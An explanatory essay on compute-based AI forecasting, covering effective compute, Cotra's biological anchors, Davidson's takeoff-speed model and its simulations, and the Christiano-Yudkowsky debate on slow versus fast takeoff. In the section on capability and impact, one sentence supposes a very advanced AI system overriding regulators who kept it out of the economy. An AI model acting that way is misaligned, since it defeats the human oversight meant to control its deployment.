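# How the compute needed for full automation affects when advanced AI arrives and how fast takeoff is

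## What effective compute, arrival date and takeoff time mean

Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate when AI systems will be able to do all the cognitive work that people do, and how long the transition from partial to full automation will take. One family of forecasting models bases both estimates largely on the amount of computation needed to train such a system. In these models, a lower requirement means an earlier date and usually a shorter transition. Forecasters disagree about how closely an early date and a short transition are linked.

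### Effective compute

Developers train a model by running it on large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it performs well. The usual unit for this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, among the most advanced systems of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022. Because the numbers are so large and so far apart, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

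A raw count of operations doesn't account for better algorithms or data, which let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in compute efficiency. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the same product and measures efficiency relative to the algorithms of 2020. For example, a training run that uses 10²⁵ FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer would need that much to get the same result with 2020 algorithms.

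Physical compute is itself a product of the training budget and the computation that each dollar buys, which gives three factors:

> effective compute = dollars spent on training × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Using a single multiplier for algorithms is a simplification. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency is currently improving about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and attributes much of the gain to better data. The gain can also depend on the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10²⁵. Experiments have shown this effect at smaller scales. In one that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older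 design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Stating the effective compute of a very large future run in 2020 terms therefore requires extrapolation, because nobody ran 2020 algorithms at that size.

### The requirement and the gap

The full-automation requirement is the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks as well as human professionals. Davidson calls such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) and says it could be a collection of narrower systems. His median guess is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, meaning that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI if they had been given that much compute and roughly two to five years to experiment with it.

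A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. Much manual work therefore has a cognitive share. When a plumber inspects a leak and decides how to fix it, that counts, and turning the wrench does not. Tasks differ greatly in importance, so Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each one by its economic value in 2020:

> weight of a task = pay that people earn while doing the task ÷ all pay that people earn

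If people earned 1% of all pay in 2020 while proofreading, proofreading would make up 1% of cognitive tasks. Fixing the weights at their 2020 values matters because automation tends to shrink the share of income that goes to the automated work.

By Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrangement of work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. AI can readily automate the task if there is also enough runtime compute, the computation available for running trained systems, to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI automates email only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, explains "can automate" more loosely, as being smart enough in theory. Davidson's definition excludes a system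 that needs several years of adaptation in each workplace.

Davidson sets the lower threshold at 20% of cognitive tasks. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labour, so AI at this threshold could add roughly $10 trillion a year if firms deployed it wherever it was profitable. He acknowledges that the choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary. One or two isolated successes, such as automated driving, could be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% the effects might already be transformative.

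The partial-to-full gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of tasks than AI that can do 20%. Davidson calls it the effective FLOP gap and guesses that it is about four orders of magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible.

### Two equations

The arrival date is the year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. A first estimate needs only a distance and a speed:

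> years to arrival = (orders of magnitude from today's largest training run to the full-automation requirement) ÷ (orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows each year)

Takeoff time is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. Its equation has the same form:

> takeoff time = (partial-to-full gap in orders of magnitude) ÷ (orders of magnitude by which effective compute grows each year while developers cross the gap)

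The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and some weaker AI requires 10³⁰, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Spending on training grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add up to 110%, provided that they are continuous rates, which compound at every instant instead of once a year. At that rate effective compute triples every year, which is a little under half an order of magnitude, so going from the weaker AI to AGI takes about 13 years.

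The same numbers also give an arrival date. In 2022, when Davidson wrote that part of the report, the largest training run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 5.5 orders of magnitude less than the weaker AI requires. At the example's growth rate, developers would reach the weaker AI after 11 to 12 years and AGI after 24, so takeoff would take up about the second half of that time.

If the requirement for AGI falls to 10³³ FLOP and the requirement for the weaker AI stays the same, the wait falls to 18 years and the takeoff to about six. If the requirement for the weaker AI also falls by the same factor of 1,000, the wait is again 18 years but the takeoff still lasts 13. So at a constant growth rate, a lower requirement for AGI makes it arrive sooner, but shortens takeoff only if the gap between the two requirements also narrows.

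The arrival date depends as much on how fast effective compute grows as on how far it has to grow. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, reports John Crox's comparison of earlier forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Forecasters had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the data put growth at about 10.7-fold. Going from 3 × 10²⁴ to 10³⁶, an increase of 11.5 orders of magnitude, would take about 21 years at the first rate and about 11 at the second. A constant rate is only a first approximation. Growth may slow if developers run out of room to raise spending, and it may speed up if AI does part of the research. The takeoff equation therefore uses the rate during the crossing, which can differ a good deal from today's.

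The takeoff equation is also approximate because takeoff time depends on what AI could automate, which requires enough runtime compute, whereas the gap covers only what AI can perform. This usually makes little difference, because a developer with enough hardware to train a system at Davidson's median requirement could then run an enormous number of copies of it. But if the requirement is very low, the hardware may be too small to run enough copies to replace all human workers at once, and full automation would then come some time after the first AGI.

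### From one threshold to two

The arrival equation comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that came out of work at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. She made six estimates, called anchors, that differ in what they count as part of that computation. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives their medians.

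| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback over seconds or minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback over hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
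| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback over weeks to decades | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65%. For these, she starts from the brain's processing speed, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and multiplies it by ten because human designs seem somewhat less efficient than the brain. A network that runs at this speed would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters if it resembled existing ones. Scaling laws, which describe how much data networks of different sizes need, then give the number of training examples. The remaining factor is the effective horizon length, the amount of data that a model must process before a developer can tell whether a small change has improved it. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns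 to run a research project might wait months, and each example would take correspondingly more compute. The horizon length was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, since values from one second to several years all seemed plausible to her. Varying it moves the median from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

She compared the resulting distribution with projections of algorithmic progress, hardware prices and willingness to spend, found a median of 2052, and rounded it to 2050. In hindsight, the anchors caused less error than the projected growth rates, although they span 13 orders of magnitude and look like the weakest part of the method. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast hardly changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out.

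Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement but shifted it up by one order of magnitude, reasoning that AI for every cognitive task is harder to build than transformative AI. He then added the lower threshold at 20% of tasks. This let him calculate a takeoff time as well as an arrival date, and model AI that is useful enough to speed up research before full automation. His simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, tracks investment, research and automation year by year instead of using a constant growth rate. Its median arrival date was 2043, ten years earlier than the comparable figure from Cotra's framework, and its median takeoff time was about three years.

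### Capability, impact and superintelligence

All of these quantities describe what AI could do. Davidson distinguishes this capability takeoff from impact takeoff, the transition from AI that significantly affects the world to AI that transforms it. Economic output is the usual measure of impact. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The *Takeoff speeds report* also measures the time from 5% to 20% annual growth.

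AI's economic impact can be more gradual or more sudden than the growth in its capabilities. Regulation, safety concerns or scarce equipment might hold back capable systems for decades, so that a fast capability takeoff has a slow effect on the economy. Or regulators might keep AI out of most of the economy until a very advanced system overrides them, making the impact sudden. Davidson thinks impact is probably more important but capability is easier to forecast, because forecasting impact requires further assumptions about law, machinery and adoption. The drawback of using capability is that nobody can currently measure directly what percentage of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate. Davidson also acknowledges some risk that such measures are artefacts of a growth model.

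Takeoff in this sense also ends at full automation. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the term for a later period, from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Davidson expects that period to last less than a year, mainly because AGI could multiply the research effort on algorithms more than tenfold. A forecast of three years from 20% to 100% automation doesn't cover that later period, and two writers who both predict a "fast takeoff" may mean different periods.

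### The assumption that compute suffices

Both reports assume that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train the AI in question with 2020 methods. Better algorithms then only reduce that amount. Without this assumption, the full-automation requirement and the distance to it are undefined, so neither equation has a meaning.

Epoch AI summarises the case for putting compute at the centre of AI forecasts. Many successful algorithms were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power, and scaling laws show regular returns to larger training runs. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach because he expected a paradigm change that no multiplier on compute could represent, just as no amount of 1900 engineering would have produced an aeroplane. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such change had occurred by early 2026 and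 that progress had stayed measurable in effective compute. This supports the compute-based approach for progress so far, but it is weaker evidence about the remaining distance, where some tasks may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet.

Davidson notes that his model also simplifies by omitting separate inputs for data and for the simulated environments in which AI systems practise, and by assuming that capabilities rise smoothly as effective compute grows. He estimates about a 6% chance of a jump near the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Such a jump could let AI cross even a wide gap in well under a year.

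## The view that a lower compute requirement means both earlier arrival and faster takeoff

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, a lower compute requirement for full automation makes AGI arrive sooner, but it shortens takeoff only if the gap between the requirements for partial and full automation also narrows. Davidson expects it to narrow, because a low requirement for full automation leaves less room for a wide gap. He also expects effective compute to grow faster during takeoff if the requirement is low, because the largest training run will probably still use a small share of the world's AI chips when takeoff begins, and AI investment will still be small enough to multiply quickly.

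He makes the same case in reverse by asking what would have to be true for takeoff to be slow. If AI well short of AGI could generate tens of trillions of dollars a year, developers would have a strong incentive to spend much more on training, and the AI itself would speed up research. The largest training run would then grow so quickly that developers would reach AGI within about ten years, unless AGI required an extremely large amount of compute. A takeoff that lasts for decades is therefore hard to reconcile with a modest compute requirement.

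### The cap on the gap

AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks takes less compute to train than AGI. It also takes more than any existing system that falls short of 20%. The gap therefore has to be smaller than the distance from existing systems to AGI:

> partial-to-full gap < orders of magnitude from the largest effective compute known to be too little for 20% of tasks to the full-automation requirement

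The largest training run in 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson's median requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, so the gap must be below 11.5 orders of magnitude, which the *Takeoff speeds report* rounds to 12. Davidson's summary mistakenly gives 7.5 for the same two numbers, a figure that would require a starting point of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Davidson tightens the cap by estimating how far the AI of 2022 was from the 20% threshold. Judging by how much GPT-3 improved on GPT-2, he thinks even 300 times the compute of the largest 2022 run, or about 10²⁷ FLOP, would be too little to reach it. He gets a higher figure by extrapolating the economic value of AI. If the systems of 2022 could have added $500 billion a year to the economy, they could have automated about 1% of cognitive tasks. That value was doubling roughly every two years, while the largest training run grew about tenfold in the same time. Going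 from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, which puts the threshold above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. He concludes that the threshold is above 10²⁷ FLOP and probably above 10²⁸.

| Full-automation requirement (FLOP) | Cap if the 20% threshold is above 10²⁷ | Cap if it is above 10²⁸ | Gap that Davidson guesses or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 3 | 2 | 2–3 |
| 10³³ | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 10³⁶ | 9 | 8 | 4 |
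| 10³⁸ | 11 | 10 | 5–6 |

The gap in the last column widens as the requirement rises, but the cap explains this only at the low end. At 10³⁶ FLOP, a cap of eight or nine orders of magnitude excludes almost nothing, since Davidson considered gaps of one to eight plausible. The cap falls below his central guess of four only when the requirement is below about 10³¹ or 10³². At the high end, he argues instead that a very high requirement would suggest that AGI has to learn from feedback that takes months to arrive, while AI trained on quick feedback could already do much valuable work. This is a judgement about how AI learns, and it could be wrong even though the cap is sound.

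When the compute requirement is low, the cap is also somewhat looser than it looks. If Davidson knew that AGI took only 10³⁰ FLOP, he would place the 20% threshold lower too, because existing systems would be closer to AGI than he had thought and so probably closer to that threshold.

The same inequality can support the opposite forecast. Someone who is convinced for other reasons that the gap is at least five orders of magnitude and the threshold is above 10²⁷ FLOP can conclude that AGI requires at least 10³² FLOP. Davidson includes this argument in his strongest case for a slow takeoff. The inequality rules out a low requirement with a wide gap, but it gives no reason to prefer a low requirement with a narrow gap over a high requirement with a wide one.

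### The rising share of the world's chips

A developer can enlarge a training run without waiting for new chips by using a larger share of existing ones. To judge how far this could go, Davidson relies on about ten hours of contract work by Drew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Lohn estimated that the world's separate graphics processors, the chips most useful for AI, could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP if they ran continuously for a year. Including weaker chips, such as those in phones, raised his estimate to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Davidson thinks these figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

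He guessed that a single training run could use at most about 10% of this total, for example 30% of the world's computing power for four months. That would allow a run of 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so in 2022 developers had room to raise the largest run's share by three to four orders of magnitude. He expected this room to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, because spending on the largest run would grow about 400-fold while the world's total computing power grew about fivefold.

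The requirement matters here because it affects when takeoff begins. Davidson estimates that if AI can perform 20% of tasks with less than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, developers will reach that threshold before 2030 and still have one to three orders of magnitude of room. If the threshold is higher, he estimates that they will have one or two. If full automation takes four orders of magnitude more compute than 20% automation, the dividing line for full automation is about 2 × 10³³ FLOP. Raising the requirement beyond that makes no difference through this mechanism, because he assumes that the room stays constant from 2030 until investors recognise AI's potential.

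In the most extreme version, one company makes a deal with the chip manufacturer TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia to buy most of a year's output, and uses it for a training run 100 times as large as any before. If AI that can do 100% of tasks needs at most 100 times as much training compute as AI that can do 20%, that run could take AI from 20% to 100% almost in one step.

Such a jump is possible only if developers still have an unused reserve of chips when takeoff begins. If they raise the share early, a low requirement no longer gives them that reserve. The strength of this mechanism therefore also depends on how much developers spend before takeoff. Davidson points out that early scaling would be a sure way to prevent the extreme scenario, though it might also make investors recognise AI's potential sooner and bring AGI forward by many years.

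### Growth from a low base

Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic value when it can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, they increase spending on chips, hardware research and software research as fast as they can. If the compute requirement is low, they wake up earlier, when these activities are still small. He expects small activities to grow faster in percentage terms.

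His evidence comes from other industries. American spending on space research grew by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, starting from very little, while spending on defence research, a much larger field, grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962. He guesses that after the wake-up, software research on AI could grow by 25% a year and semiconductor research by 17%, partly because software research cost only $10–20 billion a year, compared with about $70 billion for semiconductor research. He calls such numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Some small fields have grown quickly, but we can't tell from these figures how much faster AI investment would grow if AGI required, say, 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

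Faster growth in hardware research spending would also have little effect on a short takeoff. In Davidson's model, the computation that a dollar buys depends on all the hardware research done so far, and each doubling of that total produces roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. If growth in annual spending suddenly rises from 5% to 17%, the total takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. A takeoff of two or three years would be over by then. Spending growth from a low base can shorten such a takeoff mainly by funding more chips and more software research.

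### The simple model

Davidson first combines these growth rates in a model where AI contributes nothing to research or the economy. His central guesses for the period after the wake-up are continuous rates, so they can be added together.

| Component of effective compute | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Share of the world's chips in the largest training run | 75%, until it reaches its ceiling |
| World spending on chips | 22% |
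| FLOP per dollar | 25% at first, then gradually faster |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 31% |

Together they raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Once the share reaches its ceiling, growth falls to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Davidson also describes the share as growing about threefold a year, but a continuous rate of 75% is closer to a doubling, and the total of 0.7 fits a doubling better.

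In his example the share can rise tenfold, which covers one order of magnitude of the gap. The other three components have to cover the rest, at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year:

> takeoff time in years ≈ (gap in orders of magnitude − 1) ÷ 0.4

For a gap of four orders of magnitude, this gives a takeoff of 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight. For a gap of two orders of magnitude, it gives 2.5 years, and his own estimate is two to three. Halving the gap cuts takeoff to about a third because the rising share covers half of the narrower gap but only a quarter of the wider one.

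In the model, the length of takeoff also depends heavily on how fast the share rises. At 75% a year, a tenfold rise takes about three years, roughly as long as crossing a gap of two orders of magnitude. Room for another tenfold rise would therefore not shorten that crossing, but it would cut the time to cross the wider gap from 7.5 years to about six. Takeoff would last a year or less only if developers raised the share much faster than in Davidson's central case. He finds it conceivable that they could raise it 100-fold in one year, and equally conceivable that a tenfold rise would take four years.

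Effective compute has since grown faster than this. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in John Crox's comparison, developers would cross four orders of magnitude in just under four years and two orders in just under two years. At that rate, a narrower gap shortens takeoff only proportionally. The stronger effect in Davidson's model comes from the slowdown after the share reaches its ceiling.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give spending a smaller role. They estimate that it contributed about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year over the previous decade and contributes only 0.3 during takeoff, because developers run into limits on budgets and the number of chips. The contribution from algorithms rises from 0.4 to 0.8, mainly because AI helps with the research. Total growth is then about 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, so a gap of 3.5 orders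 of magnitude takes about three years to cross. On these numbers, takeoff is fast even though spending growth slows, so the second and third mechanisms explain less of the speed.

### The two sets of simulations

The Full Takeoff Model adds several bottlenecks missing from the simple model, and these alone lengthen takeoff from eight years to 12 in Davidson's best-guess case. Adding the work that AI does in research and the economy shortens it to five years. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson's forum post about the report, explains that the model determines what AI can do along the way by interpolating between two fixed points, the compute needed for 20% of tasks and for 100%.

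Because nearly every input is uncertain, Davidson and his collaborators ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn values. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a second set of simulations that draws the compute requirement from a lower distribution, with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP rather than about 10³⁶. In the table, AI research includes both software and hardware research.

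| Result | Median requirement | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | 10³⁶ | 2030 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
| Arrival date | 10³¹ | 2027 | 2034 | 2055 |
| Takeoff time, whole economy (years) | 10³⁶ | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Takeoff time, whole economy (years) | 10³¹ | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Takeoff time, AI research (years) | 10³⁶ | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Takeoff time, AI research (years) | 10³¹ | 1.7 | 3.7 | 9.1 |

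The model produced these dates in 2023. In the earliest 1% of outcomes in both sets, AI could automate all cognitive tasks before the end of 2025, which didn't happen. The difference between the two sets still shows how the model's results change when the compute requirement is lower.

Lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median arrival date forward by almost ten years and shortens the median takeoff by about 40%. Most of the change is among the slow takeoffs. The 90th percentile of takeoff time falls by more than six years, and the 10th by only 0.3 years. A low requirement makes long takeoffs less likely, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a takeoff will last six months or ten. The cap would produce this pattern because it removes wide gaps without changing narrow ones. Takeoff times in the two sets also overlap a great deal, so a forecaster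 who knew the requirement would still be very unsure of the takeoff time.

The takeoff times leave out simulations in which full automation doesn't arrive before 2100. The results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives an 89% chance of full automation by then for the first set, so about 11% of its simulations are left out, and far fewer of the second set's. If the missing simulations would mostly have had long takeoffs, the comparison understates how much the compute requirement affects takeoff time.

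For AI research the link is much weaker. The median falls only from 4.3 to 3.7 years, or about 14%, and the 10th percentile doesn't fall at all. The measured period starts earlier for research tasks because Davidson thinks AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In the first set, AI can automate 20% of research tasks in early autumn 2036 at the median and 20% of all tasks in spring 2038, but it can automate 100% of both in about 2043.

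This explains why takeoff takes longer in research, but not why the requirement matters less. A shortage of runtime compute may be part of the reason. Davidson notes that if AGI takes less than about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, developers may not have the hardware to run enough copies to speed up research much. The second set contains more such cases, which could offset some of the effect of narrower gaps. A low requirement therefore does not reliably predict how quickly AI research goes from partly to fully automated.

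Compared with the first set, Davidson's own forecast adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because capabilities might jump across even a wide gap. He also makes takeoffs about 30% longer in general, to allow for delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving people to new work. Both adjustments make takeoff time depend less on the requirement than it does in the simulations, because a jump can make takeoff fast even when the requirement is high, and delays can make takeoff slow even when the requirement is low.

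### What the simulations assume

In Davidson's simulations, a low requirement tends to come with a narrow gap and with fast growth in AI investment, because he gave both pairs of inputs a medium correlation. He also gave the growth rates of different kinds of AI spending a strong correlation. These correlations would tend to make early arrival go with fast takeoff even if the share of chips never changed. Davidson's plots show this pattern, but they aren't independent evidence for the link, since he built part of it into the inputs.

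He thinks he probably set the correlations too high, which would make the most extreme outcomes more extreme. But no input can fall outside the range between his conservative and aggressive values, which limits the extremes.

This problem may affect the comparison between the two sets less. Correlations in simulations of this kind usually link the ranks of inputs, so a requirement that is low for its set tends to come with a gap that is narrow for its set. If Davidson's correlations work this way, lowering the whole distribution of requirements by five orders of magnitude leaves the distributions of the gap and of investment growth unchanged. Something other than the correlations would then have to explain the fall in median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years. Rerunning both sets with the correlations at zero would show whether the correlations contribute to that fall.

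Another rule enforces the cap in the simulations. If a set of inputs implies that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research, the program keeps the requirement and redraws the other inputs. For example, a requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude would mean that AI reached the 20% threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP. Systems in 2022 had already used more compute than that without coming near 20%, so the program rejects the gap and redraws until it is narrow enough.

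This rule lowers the median gap in the first set from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. It should reject more combinations in the second set, where more of the requirements are close to existing systems. The rule is a better-founded source of the link than the correlations because it rests on an observation about what AI could do, but it depends on Davidson's estimate of how little AI could automate at the time.

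### Which inputs matter most

To find out which inputs matter most, Davidson changed one at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and kept the others fixed. For takeoff time he ranks the full-automation requirement first and the gap second. After them come:

- how much research slows down when more people work in parallel
- software returns (r)
- how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
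- how strongly the remaining human tasks hold research back
- how far longer thinking time can replace training compute

This test holds the gap fixed when the requirement changes, so the cap can't explain why the requirement ranks first. With a fixed gap and constant growth, the requirement would have no effect on takeoff time. Its rank therefore suggests that it also affects how fast developers cross the gap, as Davidson's second and third mechanisms imply, or whether they have enough runtime compute. But the requirement is also among the least certain inputs, and an input with a very wide range can rank first even if each order of magnitude has only a modest effect.

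Epoch AI itself calls this a superficial sensitivity analysis. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a detailed critique of a draft, objects that changing one input at a time can mislead if its effect depends on the values of the others. In the simple model, for example, a tenfold rise in the share of chips covers half of a gap of two orders of magnitude but only a quarter of a gap of four. A test that fixes the gap at four therefore understates how much the rising share matters when the gap is narrower.

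The reviewer suggests averaging the effect of each input over all values of the others, testing inputs in pairs, and reporting how strongly each input correlates with takeoff time across all simulations. The last measure would reflect the correlations that Davidson built in, so it couldn't show by itself how much of the link comes from the model itself.

The reviewer also calculates how large the forecast's error could be from ignoring that some algorithms gain more from scale than others. In this estimate, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grows with the 0.18 power of training compute. The advantage would grow about 150-fold between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP, which a fixed multiplier would not account for.

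If this pattern holds for future algorithms, a high requirement would delay AGI, and a low one would bring it forward, by less than Davidson's model implies. Gaps at high levels of compute would also take less time to cross. Both effects would weaken the link between a lower requirement and earlier arrival and faster takeoff, but the calculation extends a relationship measured on small models across many orders of magnitude.

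The reviewer expects early arrival and fast takeoff to come together because a new training method or way of prompting could take AI the rest of the way to full automation within a few years. The model, which assumes smooth growth in effective compute, doesn't capture this possibility. If progress does follow the model, the reviewer expects a slower takeoff than Davidson forecasts, because the gap is probably wider than he assumes.

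## The view that a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner

Lowering the compute needed for full automation tends to bring AGI sooner and shorten takeoff. If that requirement stays fixed and only the gap between partial and full automation widens, AGI also arrives sooner, but takeoff lasts longer. Davidson calls this a tradeoff between takeoff speed and timelines, and says the size of the gap controls it.

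A wider gap brings full automation sooner because AI becomes useful earlier. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is two orders of magnitude, AI can't perform 20% of cognitive tasks until a training run reaches 10³⁴ FLOP. If the gap is six orders of magnitude, AI can do so at 10³⁰ FLOP, which developers reach years earlier. From then on, AI attracts investment and does part of the research. Takeoff lasts longer because it starts further from AGI, but people have to make less of the total progress without AI's help.

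### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2018) made a related claim in *Takeoff speeds*, under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He thought that people who expect fast and slow takeoffs disagree mainly about what happens before superintelligent AI. In his fast scenario, weaker systems may have significant effects, but nothing compared with those of the first AGI, and growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In his slow scenario, the weaker systems already transform the world. He concluded that slow takeoff seemed to mean "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner".

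This conclusion is about the impact of AI before superintelligence. Davidson added the claim that full automation itself arrives sooner and the assumption of a fixed compute requirement, neither of which Christiano makes there. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a forum post about the terminology, says that Christiano's own forecast paired a smooth takeoff with a late arrival. Its author weakly expects a smooth takeoff to be faster in calendar time on average.

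Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in 2021. Yudkowsky objected that the two views imply different dates for when superintelligence becomes reachable, because the date depends on how intelligence improves with more resources. He would draw the slow curve starting to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and peaking later. Christiano's conclusion is then true relative to the date of superintelligence but may be false relative to today. Davidson's version avoids this objection by fixing the compute that AGI requires and then calculating the date.

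Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would have much effect. Christiano reasoned that before developers build a very intelligent AI, they will probably build a slightly worse one that would produce almost as much growth. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano thought the comparison was misleading because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will optimise each AI system for it. Yudkowsky still thought the step from chimpanzees to humans showed that a small change in design can add a wide range of abilities at once.

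His second reason was that regulation can keep useful systems from having much effect. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes most of the time. This is a bigger problem for Christiano's claim about the world as a whole than for Davidson's claim about the arrival date, which depends on AI being useful in AI research and chip production. Davidson expects shorter delays in those areas because they face fewer regulations and don't depend on customers' trust. The comparison with chimpanzees is a problem for both claims, because an AI that resembled a chimpanzee wouldn't be useful in a laboratory either.

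### How much partial automation adds

*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, uses OpenAI's coding model Codex to illustrate the feedback in which AI helps create new AI. If Codex does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, more advanced systems might do 2%, 5% or 50%, and AGI could do all of it. The Full Takeoff Model uses a formula from the economics of automation to convert these percentages into a rate of progress.

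Suppose AI takes over a share *x* of tasks and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. Each remaining task then has 1/(1 − *x*) times as many workers. If AI increases output on its own tasks to match, total output rises by the same factor. At 50% automation, for example, each remaining task has twice as many workers and total output doubles.

AI can also produce far more on its tasks than people did, because firms can run many copies of it. This helps less and less, since the tasks that people still do hold back the total. Davidson represents this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

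> total output = (average over all tasks of output per task^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well a surplus on one task makes up for a shortage on another. When ρ is negative, a task with unlimited output adds nothing to the average, so only the tasks that people still do limit the total. Working this through gives a range for the boost to output:

> minimum = 1/(1 − x)
>
> maximum = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

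Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent in the second formula three.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Minimum boost | Maximum boost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The minimum assumes that people move to the remaining tasks immediately. The maximum assumes an unlimited number of AI copies, and it depends heavily on ρ, for which Davidson has only weakly relevant evidence. If ρ were −1.25, the exponent would be 1.8, and the maximum at 50% automation would be 3.5 times instead of eight times.

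Davidson applies the same formula to research, with annual research effort in place of economic output. The boost from AI multiplies human research effort, so if firms double that effort and AI doubles its effect, the total quadruples. Automation also raises the money available for training. If it lifts economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. The full model adds tasks that only machinery can do or, in software research, that only computing power for experiments can do. These tasks limit the gain even when AI copies are unlimited.

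*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives modest guesses for the start of takeoff: AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast if AI did 20% of its cognitive tasks, and 1.8 times as fast if AI did 40%. Both are close to the formula's minimums of 1.25 and 1.67. The report also suggests that AI may be able to do 40% of research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the whole economy.

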